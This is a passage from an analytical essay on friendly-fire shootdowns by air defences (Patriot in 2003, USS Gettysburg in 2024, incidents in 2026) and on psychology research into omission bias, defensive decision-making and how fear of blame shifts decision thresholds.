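Carlson himself erred that day by staying silent, and nobody punished him for it. He was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would shoot, but he reasoned that the crew of an Aegis cruiser must know something he didn't. He later told Evans that he took some responsibility for the outcome. He had told the investigators that the two ships together had enough information to prevent the shooting, but he thought they dropped the point. If he had spoken up and the aircraft had been a real attacker, his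 words would have been on the record, whereas his silence left an inquiry nothing to charge him with.

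## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003 to 2026

The captain of the Vincennes used reports called out by his crew to decide whether to fire. For the American Patriot batteries used in Iraq in 2003, the people who programmed a computer with the features that identify a missile had made much of that decision in advance. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. The batteries' main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which they did well, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

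### A landing jet that met the criteria for a missile

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. These missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew seemed to be the target. They queried the contact electronically, got no reply and fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

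The computer had applied two tests to the Tornado. It compared the aircraft's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent with stored criteria, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. It also checked for a reply from the aircraft's transponder, part of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. If a contact met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and sent no reply, the computer labelled it as one. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a fast jet coming down to land met them.

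Broad criteria work like a low threshold. The designer decides which flight paths the computer will treat as missiles, and broader criteria cover more types of missile but also more aircraft. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". This would have been largely a correction for the base rate, because a battery in Kuwait does not need to detect a type of missile that Iraq does not own. If the intelligence about Iraq's missiles is wrong, however, one of them may reach the battery without a warning from the computer. A designer who writes one set of criteria for every possible war avoids that risk but puts friendly pilots in more danger. Nothing in the inquiry's summary indicates that anybody chose the broad criteria out of fear of punishment.

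### One minute to overrule the computer

The crew still had to decide whether to launch, and they had about a minute. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

The crew also had almost nothing to check the computer against. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of what was in the air. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. In that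 case, the missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference, although the board counted them as a contributory factor.

An operator who sees only the computer's conclusion cannot add evidence to it, and can only choose to fire less often. The crew could have gained evidence by waiting, and the board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the contact had been an anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew while they waited.

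The board named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the faulty transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement had not been robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East, put more weight on the transponder. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

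It was reasonable not to punish the crew, who had done what their orders and training required. But neither published account identifies who chose the criteria, so the people with the most control over the threshold faced no visible punishment for a false alarm that killed two airmen.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The second shootdown came in April, when a Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy one.

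The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. The panel warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three general weaknesses. The first was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was that air-defence systems did not share information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

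The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq fired few missiles. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and the panel put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. Under the threshold formula, if the two errors are equally bad, evidence justifies firing only when it is at least 4,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must still be 80 times as likely to come from a missile. No fixed setting suits both these conditions and a heavy attack. With as many missiles in the air as friendly aircraft, and a miss still 50 times as bad, the battery should fire unless the evidence is more than 50 times as likely to come from a friendly aircraft as from a missile.

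Patriot's error rate was low. With about 60 batteries deployed, the panel estimated millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in, say, two million encounters is a rate of one in a million, close to what Naka aimed for on each decision of his Arctic alarm. But a false alarm in Iraq could launch a missile rather than just ring a bell, as it did in the Arctic.

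In the Tornado case, both the threshold and the information were flawed, and correcting either would probably have saved the aircraft. Tighter criteria might have excluded its flight path, and the board was certain that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The public findings on the F/A-18 support only the panel's general criticisms.

### Giving the operator more control

The panel mainly proposed to fix the automatic protocol by giving operators more oversight and control of a battery's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews took this to mean that Patriot had been given too much autonomy. The full report is secret, and the public summary does not specify who would have to approve a launch or how an operator should do so during an attack.

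More human control slows the response. A minute was enough for one crew to consider one contact, but several missiles arriving together would leave only seconds for each. The panel expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with batteries facing missiles and aircraft at the same time. In such a war, requiring human approval could let through missiles that an automatic battery would have stopped. Unless operators have information that the computer lacks, requiring their approval may only delay the launch.

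The British recommendations would sacrifice much less protection because they mainly concern information. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit to show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The board also asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations. The published flight procedures had not taken into account the location of the Patriot batteries or the reach of their missiles. Changes like these make friendly aircraft easier to recognise without requiring batteries to respond more slowly to missiles.

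### USS Gettysburg

Two decades later, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had the Aegis system, as the Vincennes did, fired on two friendly jets. The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and was responsible for the air and missile defence of the whole carrier group. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack American naval forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. The table follows the account in Air Force Times and gives times in Greenwich time; it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.

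| Time, 21 December 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 pm | The carrier group launches strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. |
| About 6 pm to just after 9 pm | Link 16, the data link that connects the ships and aircraft, stops working. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected. Commanders reassign more strike jets to air defence, and the Gettysburg's captain calls his superiors to voice concern. |
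| 11:25 to 11:26 pm | The Gettysburg fires two missiles at two returning F/A-18s. One destroys its target and the other misses. |
| From 11:25 pm | The carrier group's lawyer notices friendly markings on a contact labelled as a missile. A voice on the radio calls, "Stop shooting at us." |
| Until almost 11:30 pm | The group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire. |

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its pilot and weapons officer saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then a missile heading towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out before the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

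Much of the equipment was failing that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes weeks of trouble with Link 16 and an IFF system that sometimes showed old data or failed to match replies to the right contacts. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the engagement. The radar plane overhead also had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports these problems but states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

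The crew also had little practice with the carrier's aircraft. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day training exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew had no part in planning that night's strikes, and its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

### Silence from a broken receiver

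The crew had poor information and did not know how poor it was. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had just changed and the new team was unaware that the IFF system was malfunctioning. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the team took them for cruise missiles. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

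A rough calculation shows how much this belief could matter. Suppose that a working IFF system fails to get a reply from one friendly jet in 100, and that missiles never reply. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. If a contact had a one-in-five chance of being a missile beforehand, silence raises the probability to 96%. If a fault makes the system miss half of all friendly replies, silence is twice as likely from a missile as from a jet, and the probability rises to 33%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will act as if the probability were 96%. If they also think that every friendly jet has landed, they will start from a probability far above one in five.

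A captain who knew the true figure might still have fired. By the calculation applied earlier to the Vincennes, a 5% chance of an attack justifies firing when the only harmless explanation is a two-seat fighter, so at 33% a captain who had to decide at once should shoot. Requiring the Gettysburg to be more certain before firing would have been a poor remedy, because the next contact might well have been a missile. An official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*) that the group had shot down two real cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident.

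But the captain had more to go on than the silence. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reported that the investigation found watch teams across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigation criticised them for a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Carlson had also failed to speak up firmly on the Sides in 1988. The main fault on the Gettysburg therefore seems to have been a mistaken expectation, which the broken equipment made much more dangerous. The published findings give little reason to think that the threshold for firing was too low.

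The five minutes without a cease-fire order matter less than they seem to, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. An order given after the first launch could not have saved the first jet, and only a very quick one could have protected the second. The investigation nevertheless found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. After that shot, the lack of an order mainly endangered the third jet. Ordering a cease-fire during a missile attack also risks letting a real missile through, but investigators attributed the failures to informality and poor communication within the group, not to fear of blame.

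### Punishments that the Navy would not publish

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They applied a stricter standard than Fogarty had for the Vincennes, because they judged the captain by all the information available to him and not only by what he had used. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his understanding of the situation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the findings, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

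Captain Justin Hodges handed over command of the Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the shootdown. He had commanded the ship for two years, and Navy officials described the handover as routine and on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) states that another officer "relieved" him, which in naval usage can mean only that one captain took over from another. The public record therefore does not show that the Navy dismissed him for the shootdown.

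The Navy treated the captain of the Truman very differently from Hodges. In February 2025 the carrier collided with a merchant ship, causing no serious injuries. The Navy removed its captain about a week later, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The Navy may be more forgiving of an officer who fires because he believes he is defending his ships than of one whose ship hits another in a crowded sea lane. But Hodges's tour was ending anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence of this.

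The Navy released the investigation in December 2025 with the names of those responsible and any punishments blacked out. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against all the operators involved, but said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that these actions could range from making someone requalify for a watch position to procedures under military law.

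Before the release, someone had posted aircrew members' accounts of the shootdown on social media. Investigators looked into why and found that the crew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat, and because "there seemed to be a lack of accountability". The Navy has since answered the first complaint. It spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, started 15 training initiatives and discovered that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The public cannot tell whether the Navy punished anyone severely, though the aircrew may know more.

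A secret punishment may still change the behaviour of the person who receives it, but other captains cannot learn from it how their superiors weigh a false alarm against a miss. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units, so other crews could at least learn from the technical and human failures.

### Four more American jets in 2026

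In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. According to sources cited in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, one of the pilots was hit again about a month later, this time by a surface-to-air missile during a mission over Iran. The available accounts do not explain why the Kuwaiti defences fired on the three jets. A fault such as a wrong label, a missing flight plan or a failed IFF link could have affected several decisions, or the operators could have been instructed to fire on anything unidentified. Without findings on what the operators saw and what their orders were, neither explanation is much better supported than the other.

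The loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is even less clear. Iranian forces had earlier launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was under way.

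An American official told Toropin (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*) that American forces had fired on the F-16 before it crashed. Slayton (2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*) reported that it was still unclear whether they had hit it directly. Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, but Iranian accounts conflicted, and Central Command did not identify the type.

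Two days after the crash, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would stop using the term "friendly fire" and would instead describe any engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units as "Incorrect Targeting". Unlike the old term, the new one doesn't indicate that the victims were on the same side as whoever fired. In ordinary English, it would apply equally to a mistaken attack on an airliner.

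The label will not help investigators determine where the fault lay. They will need to find out whether the F-16's transponder was working, what the other crew's instruments showed, and how long that crew had to decide. They will also need to know how many drones and missiles were in the air, because a threshold for firing that is reckless when there is no attack may be sensible during one.

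## Experiments and surveys on blame and self-protection

The US Navy reprimanded two officers of the Stark, who had not fired, and disciplined nobody on the Vincennes for shooting down an airliner. By contrast, participants in psychology experiments who judge harmful acts and omissions differently usually blame the acts more. This omission bias can affect an operator who has never faced a sanction, because most people can guess which error others will blame them for. The bias has exceptions, probably including a warship's crew on watch.

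### Vaccines and salad dressing

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wants the child to survive should accept up to 9 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most participants gave a figure well below that, and that the average among them was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

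Someone who accepts at most 5 deaths from a vaccine that prevents 10 flu deaths counts a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu. If a gunner weighed his own missile's victims against an attacker's victims in the same way, and either error would kill the same number of people, the probability at which he fires would rise from 50% to 67% under the threshold formula.

Baron and Ritov add that the reluctance fell sharply when the experimenters said the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Many participants therefore seem to have objected less to acting than to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. In a later survey, parents who showed the bias in test questions were more likely to resist a real whooping cough vaccine. But parents who refused it were also more likely to think that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice, which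 is an ordinary reason to refuse.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether such studies had found a bias towards omission. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, recount critics' objections that naming a maximum tolerable death rate is an unfamiliar calculation and that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a fairer test. Some parents may also refuse to consider any option that could kill a child, which differs from preferring to do nothing.

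Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, mostly used stories that need no arithmetic. In one, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing at the restaurant where they are eating contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet when Lendl orders it himself. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

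Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police about a car accident or says nothing while they charge the wrong driver. Here, 39 students (68%) rated the silence as less bad, and none rated it as worse. Students who rated the act and the omission differently put them about 28 points apart, on average, on a 100-point scale. When asked to act as jurors, 34 students wanted John to pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and none wanted the reverse.

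Readers might assume that a person who acts wants the harm more than one who stays silent. To test this, Spranca and his colleagues told 36 new participants that John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it. Of the 33 who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, only 10 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. Part of the gap in the first experiment therefore probably came from guesses about motive, although the researchers had changed other details too.

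The bias seldom led people to prefer the riskier option. In a medical version, 48 people compared leaving an infection untreated, which carried a 20% risk of brain damage, to a treatment that carried a 15% risk. They rated doing nothing above the safer treatment in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%). When the researchers swapped the risks, people rated the more dangerous treatment above doing nothing in only 3 of 144 (2%). One participant who preferred doing nothing despite the higher risk explained that, with the treatment, "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

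### How well the effect holds up

Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and witness stories online with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare a lie directly with a silence. Participants still rated the harmful acts as more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. This measure, written d, works in the same way as d′. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of the harmful act would judge it more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the omission would judge the omission about 63 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

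These readers also thought that the people who acted had intended the harm more than those who did not act, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations. This matters outside the laboratory because inquiry boards and newspaper readers seldom know for certain what an operator intended.

The effect extends beyond stories about injury. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, found it for all twelve offences they tested, including property offences and disloyalty to a group. But Bartels (2008) found that when people judged two options side by side, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone did the harm or allowed it. Moral rules influenced approval when people saw one decision in isolation. Military inquiries usually look at decisions in isolation too, since they examine a single shootdown or missed attack that has just happened.

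### When people expect action

Inaction can look worse than action after an earlier failure. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) tested this in four experiments in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*. In one, participants read about two football coaches who both lost a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it unchanged. If earlier matches had gone well, or the story did not mention any, participants expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. If both teams had also lost their previous match, they expected more regret from the coach who changed nothing. A recent failure makes action the normal response, and people can easily imagine that the normal response would have worked.

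What counts as normal depends on more than the last result. Gilad Feldman, who also worked on the replication, separated a person's past behaviour, other people's expectations and social norms, and found that each had a distinct effect on regret. In 1991, Spranca and his colleagues had reported that a few participants favoured treating an epidemic because it seemed better to do something than to wait. The researchers suggested that this intuition might predominate where people expect action.

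A person's role also changes what others expect of them. Several of the students who excused John said that it was not his responsibility to warn Lendl, while some who condemned the silent witness said that she had a duty to tell the truth. Haidt and Baron (1996) studied such roles directly in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) report that participants in that study blamed a superior much more than an ordinary employee for the same harmful action. This result concerns an act, so it does not prove that a duty reverses omission bias, but it does suggest that people compare someone's conduct with what the role requires and not just with doing nothing.

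A bystander can also argue that the harm would have happened without him. In another of the 1991 experiments, a soldier wanted to avoid a dangerous mission and let a radio message go unreceived. About half of the 27 participants judged him more harshly when his body was blocking the antenna than when the antenna was already pointing the wrong way. This excuse does not work for a guard, because his job is to prevent the harm.

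People may blame guards and air-defence crews as much for a miss as for a mistaken shot, or more. Two of the conditions that weaken or reverse omission bias were present on the Vincennes. The ship's orders made defending it a responsibility, and the recent disaster on the Stark had followed inaction. If these findings apply to the Gulf, the crew had reason to expect more sympathy for firing than for waiting, even if nobody had reprimanded the officers of the Stark. It is uncertain whether they apply, because participants judged invented people, many of the questions were about regret instead of blame, and nobody in the stories was under fire.

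Whether people expect action also depends on who is judging. Naval investigators start from the crew's duty to protect the ship, so they see firing a missile as an expected response. An airline passenger's family assumes that warships leave airliners alone, so they see the same missile as an outrage. If the recent disaster was a shootdown of friendly aircraft rather than a missed attack, people would want crews to start holding fire, so the next captain may find caution easier to defend.

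### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

People's views about errors also depend on whether the errors have happened yet. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, ran six preregistered experiments with 3,484 American adults. They asked how important it was to prevent a kind of mistake and how important it was to fix that kind of mistake afterwards. For punishments, participants thought it more important to prevent criminals from escaping justice than to correct such escapes later, but more important to correct wrongful convictions than to prevent them.

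The same pattern holds for rewards. If a welfare office is trying to catch cheats, paying a cheat is a miss and turning away an honest claimant is a false positive. People again put prevention first for misses and correction first for false positives. Rude and Shaddy's explanation is that before anything goes wrong, people think about the wrongdoers a policy should stop. Afterwards, they can more easily picture themselves as the careful driver whose insurance premium went up by mistake than as the reckless driver whose premium mistakenly stayed the same.

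Designers set a threshold before errors occur, while the public judges the system after some have occurred. A designer who follows public opinion when writing the rules may therefore choose a low threshold and later face anger about the resulting false positives. According to UCLA Anderson Review, participants held stronger opinions about correcting mistakes than about preventing them, so the later reaction may also be the stronger one. Rude and Shaddy take no position on whether the difference is a mistake.

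Caring more about correcting errors than preventing them is at least understandable where correction works. A company can reconnect a computer that its software isolated by mistake, and doing that a few times may be cheaper than letting in an intruder. But nobody can correct the shooting down of an airliner, so for errors of that kind, a focus on correction comes too late.

### Choosing what protects oneself

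Expecting blame can change what people do as well as what they say about others. *The Omission Strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this with a game in which one player could take money from another, either by an active move or by letting the money come to him. In some games a third player could punish the taker by reducing his payment. Takers chose the omission more often when punishment was possible. DeScioli and colleagues therefore regard the preference for omissions as a strategy for avoiding condemnation rather than a mere error of judgement. Players did not have to decide whether a threat was real, but the experiment is direct evidence that a possible sanction can push people towards the option that others will blame less.

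The comparable behaviour in an organisation is a defensive decision, in which someone protects themselves by choosing an option they believe is worse for the organisation or its client. For *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

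The managers' examples were mostly about colleagues, and few managers mentioned the law. One manager expected a senior manager to damage the team but kept him to avoid the conflict of moving him. Sixteen months later, some of the team's services had stalled and staff were looking for other jobs. Another manager gave a post to a weaker internal candidate under pressure from superiors. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors for 19%.

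How a team dealt with failure was the best predictor of defensive decisions that the researchers found. They asked, among other things, whether the team first looked for the person responsible after an error, and whether someone who made a mistake was better off hiding it. Managers in teams with a more constructive approach reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). So did managers who were more satisfied with their jobs (−0.22) and those who spoke up more readily to their superiors (−0.15). Managers whose work was directly subject to local politics reported about as many defensive decisions as the rest.

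The measured factors together explained only 13% of the variation between managers. The study's text and regression table also contradict each other on whether age and experience raise or lower the number of defensive decisions, so neither result is safe to use.

Self-report limits these findings. Managers passed the invitation down the hierarchy, and the researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 of the organisation's 20,000 managers received it. They think the true figures are higher than the reported ones, because people underreport their own bad decisions and superiors with something to hide may not have forwarded the invitation. This is plausible, but the reported figures may also be too high. The question began by telling managers that such decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit to, and a decision can have a "defensive component" without being a plainly worse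 choice. Raters judged that only 298 of the managers' 386 examples concerned defensive decisions, so some managers had evidently taken the term more broadly than the researchers meant it.

The correlations also cannot establish what caused what. Respondents described both their team and their own conduct in the same questionnaire. A blaming team may make its manager defensive, but a manager who has made poor decisions may also prefer to remember the team as blaming.

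In threat response, whether a defensive decision is an act or an omission matters as much as how often such decisions are made. Keeping the unsuitable manager was an omission, while hiring a consulting firm to approve a decision already made, so that somebody else can take the blame, is an act. A company that counts both together cannot tell whether fear is making its staff too slow or too quick to act.

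Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, developed a scale with two parts. The first measures avoidance, with statements such as "I like to leave risky decisions to others", and the second measures willingness to take decisions whose outcome is uncertain. Neither part measures needless action, so a doctor who orders pointless scans for fear of a lawsuit, or an operator who isolates every suspicious computer, could score low on avoidance. The final ten statements also don't cover whether the person believed that another option would have been better for the organisation, so a high score may reflect ordinary caution. For example, someone who always checks with management before deciding may be following the rules.

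The researchers gave the scale to 187 British workers six weeks after asking about their working conditions. Those who had felt safe taking risks in their team reported less avoidance and more willingness to decide, while those who had feared for their jobs reported the opposite. The six-week gap makes it less likely that a passing mood produced both answers, though the researchers accept that people may blame their organisation to justify their own defensiveness. The result is consistent with the sanction model, in which a harsher personal penalty for error changes the choice even when the evidence stays the same.

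### Patients who could not sue

Doctors report even more defensive behaviour than managers. In a 2005 survey cited by Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 93% of 824 American physicians said that they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, biopsies or antibiotics. Estimates of the cost vary widely. Marx-Fleck and colleagues quote an estimate of 2% to 3% of American health spending, or about $46 billion a year, while Artinger and colleagues quote one of 30%, from the company Jackson Healthcare. Asking doctors is a poor way to find out how much care is given only because of the law, since a doctor may order a scan out of caution, habit or fear of a lawsuit and may not know which was the real reason.

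A better test needs two groups of patients who differ in whether they can sue. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) found such groups in the American military's health system. During the study period, active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could. Everyone, including the service members, could sue over care at a civilian hospital.

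To separate the effect of immunity from lawsuits from differences in age and health, Frakes and Gruber compared the gap between soldiers and their families in military hospitals with the gap in civilian hospitals, where both groups could sue. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. They estimated that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they call the evidence suggestive.

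An effect of 5% is a lot of money, but far less than 30%. The estimate also covers only hospital inpatients in one system. Families who sue over care at a military hospital sue the government rather than the doctor, so private doctors may feel more pressure. Still, the comparison provides much stronger evidence than the surveys do that sanctions change decisions, because it does not rely on people's accounts of their own motives.

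Lawsuits push doctors towards action, whereas omission bias favours inaction. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour has an obvious reason to complain, while one who had a needless scan is usually relieved. The expected penalty for a miss is therefore larger, so doctors protect themselves by doing more. In the vaccination experiments, people protected themselves, or their consciences, by doing less. Because fear does not always lead to inaction, a designer who wants to predict how it will move a threshold needs to know which error leads to a complaint.

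The lack of harm to patients suggests that much of the extra care did little for them. If doctors without immunity had been catching many more serious illnesses, patients whose doctors had immunity should have done worse. But rare misses might not show up in such a comparison, and those are often the ones that end in court.

### Whether a wrongful act deserves more blame

Calling this pattern a "bias" implies that people are mistaken to blame acts more than omissions. Many philosophers think they are right, and in most places the law also treats acts as worse. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, it is worse to do harm than to allow an equal harm, because people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved. The passengers of Iran Air Flight 655 had a claim not to be killed by the Vincennes. The sailors on the Stark had a claim to their officers' protection, but an Iraqi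 pilot killed them, and he bears responsibility that an officer who was slow to react does not.

Judgements about causation support the same conclusion. Of the 26 students who judged John's act worse and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said he played a greater part in the outcome when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified judging the act worse. Cushman and Young (2011) found more generally that the distinction between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mainly through judgements about what caused the harm.

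Spranca and colleagues reply that this uses the wrong idea of a cause, because what matters for a decision is whether another available option would have changed the outcome. John could have saved Lendl from his stomach ache with a single sentence. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the difference between acts and omissions is hard to define and that any difference that remains has no moral importance. On one of his definitions, there are only a few ways to do an act and countless ways not to do it. John can recommend the dressing in only a handful of sentences, but he can fail to warn Lendl by talking about the weather, eating his bread or leaving the room, and it is hard to see why the number of ways should affect how guilty he is.

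Defenders of the doctrine usually answer with cases. In one, a dictator will shoot ten prisoners unless you shoot one. Most people feel they should refuse, even though more prisoners will die. Spranca and his colleagues suggest that giving in would encourage other dictators, so a consequentialist can refuse as well. They add that philosophers' intuitions may suffer from the same bias as everyone else's. This second reply will not satisfy someone who takes such intuitions as evidence about morality, because it can be used to dismiss any of them.

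A more practical argument for punishing action more than inaction is that usually only one person commits a harmful act, while thousands may fail to prevent a death. The law can hardly punish them all. But the number of people who failed to act seems to have little effect on how people judge an individual. When the 1991 researchers added a second witness who also kept silent, only 3 of 27 participants changed their view of the first in the expected direction. The argument is also weak for a watch officer, who is named on the roster. It is stronger for someone like Captain Carlson of the Sides, who was one of many people who could have spoken up.

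Baron argues on consequentialist grounds in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that people who prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act end up with worse results by the standard of their own goals. In 1991, though, he and his colleagues had allowed that people might make better judgements overall by consistently respecting the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to calculate the consequences each time. Acts are often better evidence of bad intentions, and somebody who fails to act may not have known that he could help. A consequentialist can therefore punish wrongful acts more severely as a rule, as long as the rule leads to less harm.

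Accepting the doctrine would raise the threshold for firing, but misses would still matter. In the earlier estimate for the Vincennes, a captain who counts all lives equally should be 89% sure of an attack before he fires at what may be an airliner. If he counts the deaths he would cause as twice as bad as the deaths he would fail to prevent, he should be 94% sure. If the only harmless explanation is a fighter with a crew of two, the same weighting raises the threshold from 5% to 10%.

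It is less clear how the doctrine applies to the designer of an automatic system, who sets a threshold rather than deciding whether to act in each case. Setting the threshold is an act, and it leads to a predictable number of false alarms and misses. A defender of the doctrine can answer that the attacker, not the designer, kills the victims of a miss. But a designer who knowingly chooses a setting that will miss a quarter of attacks cannot claim that he merely allowed those misses to happen.

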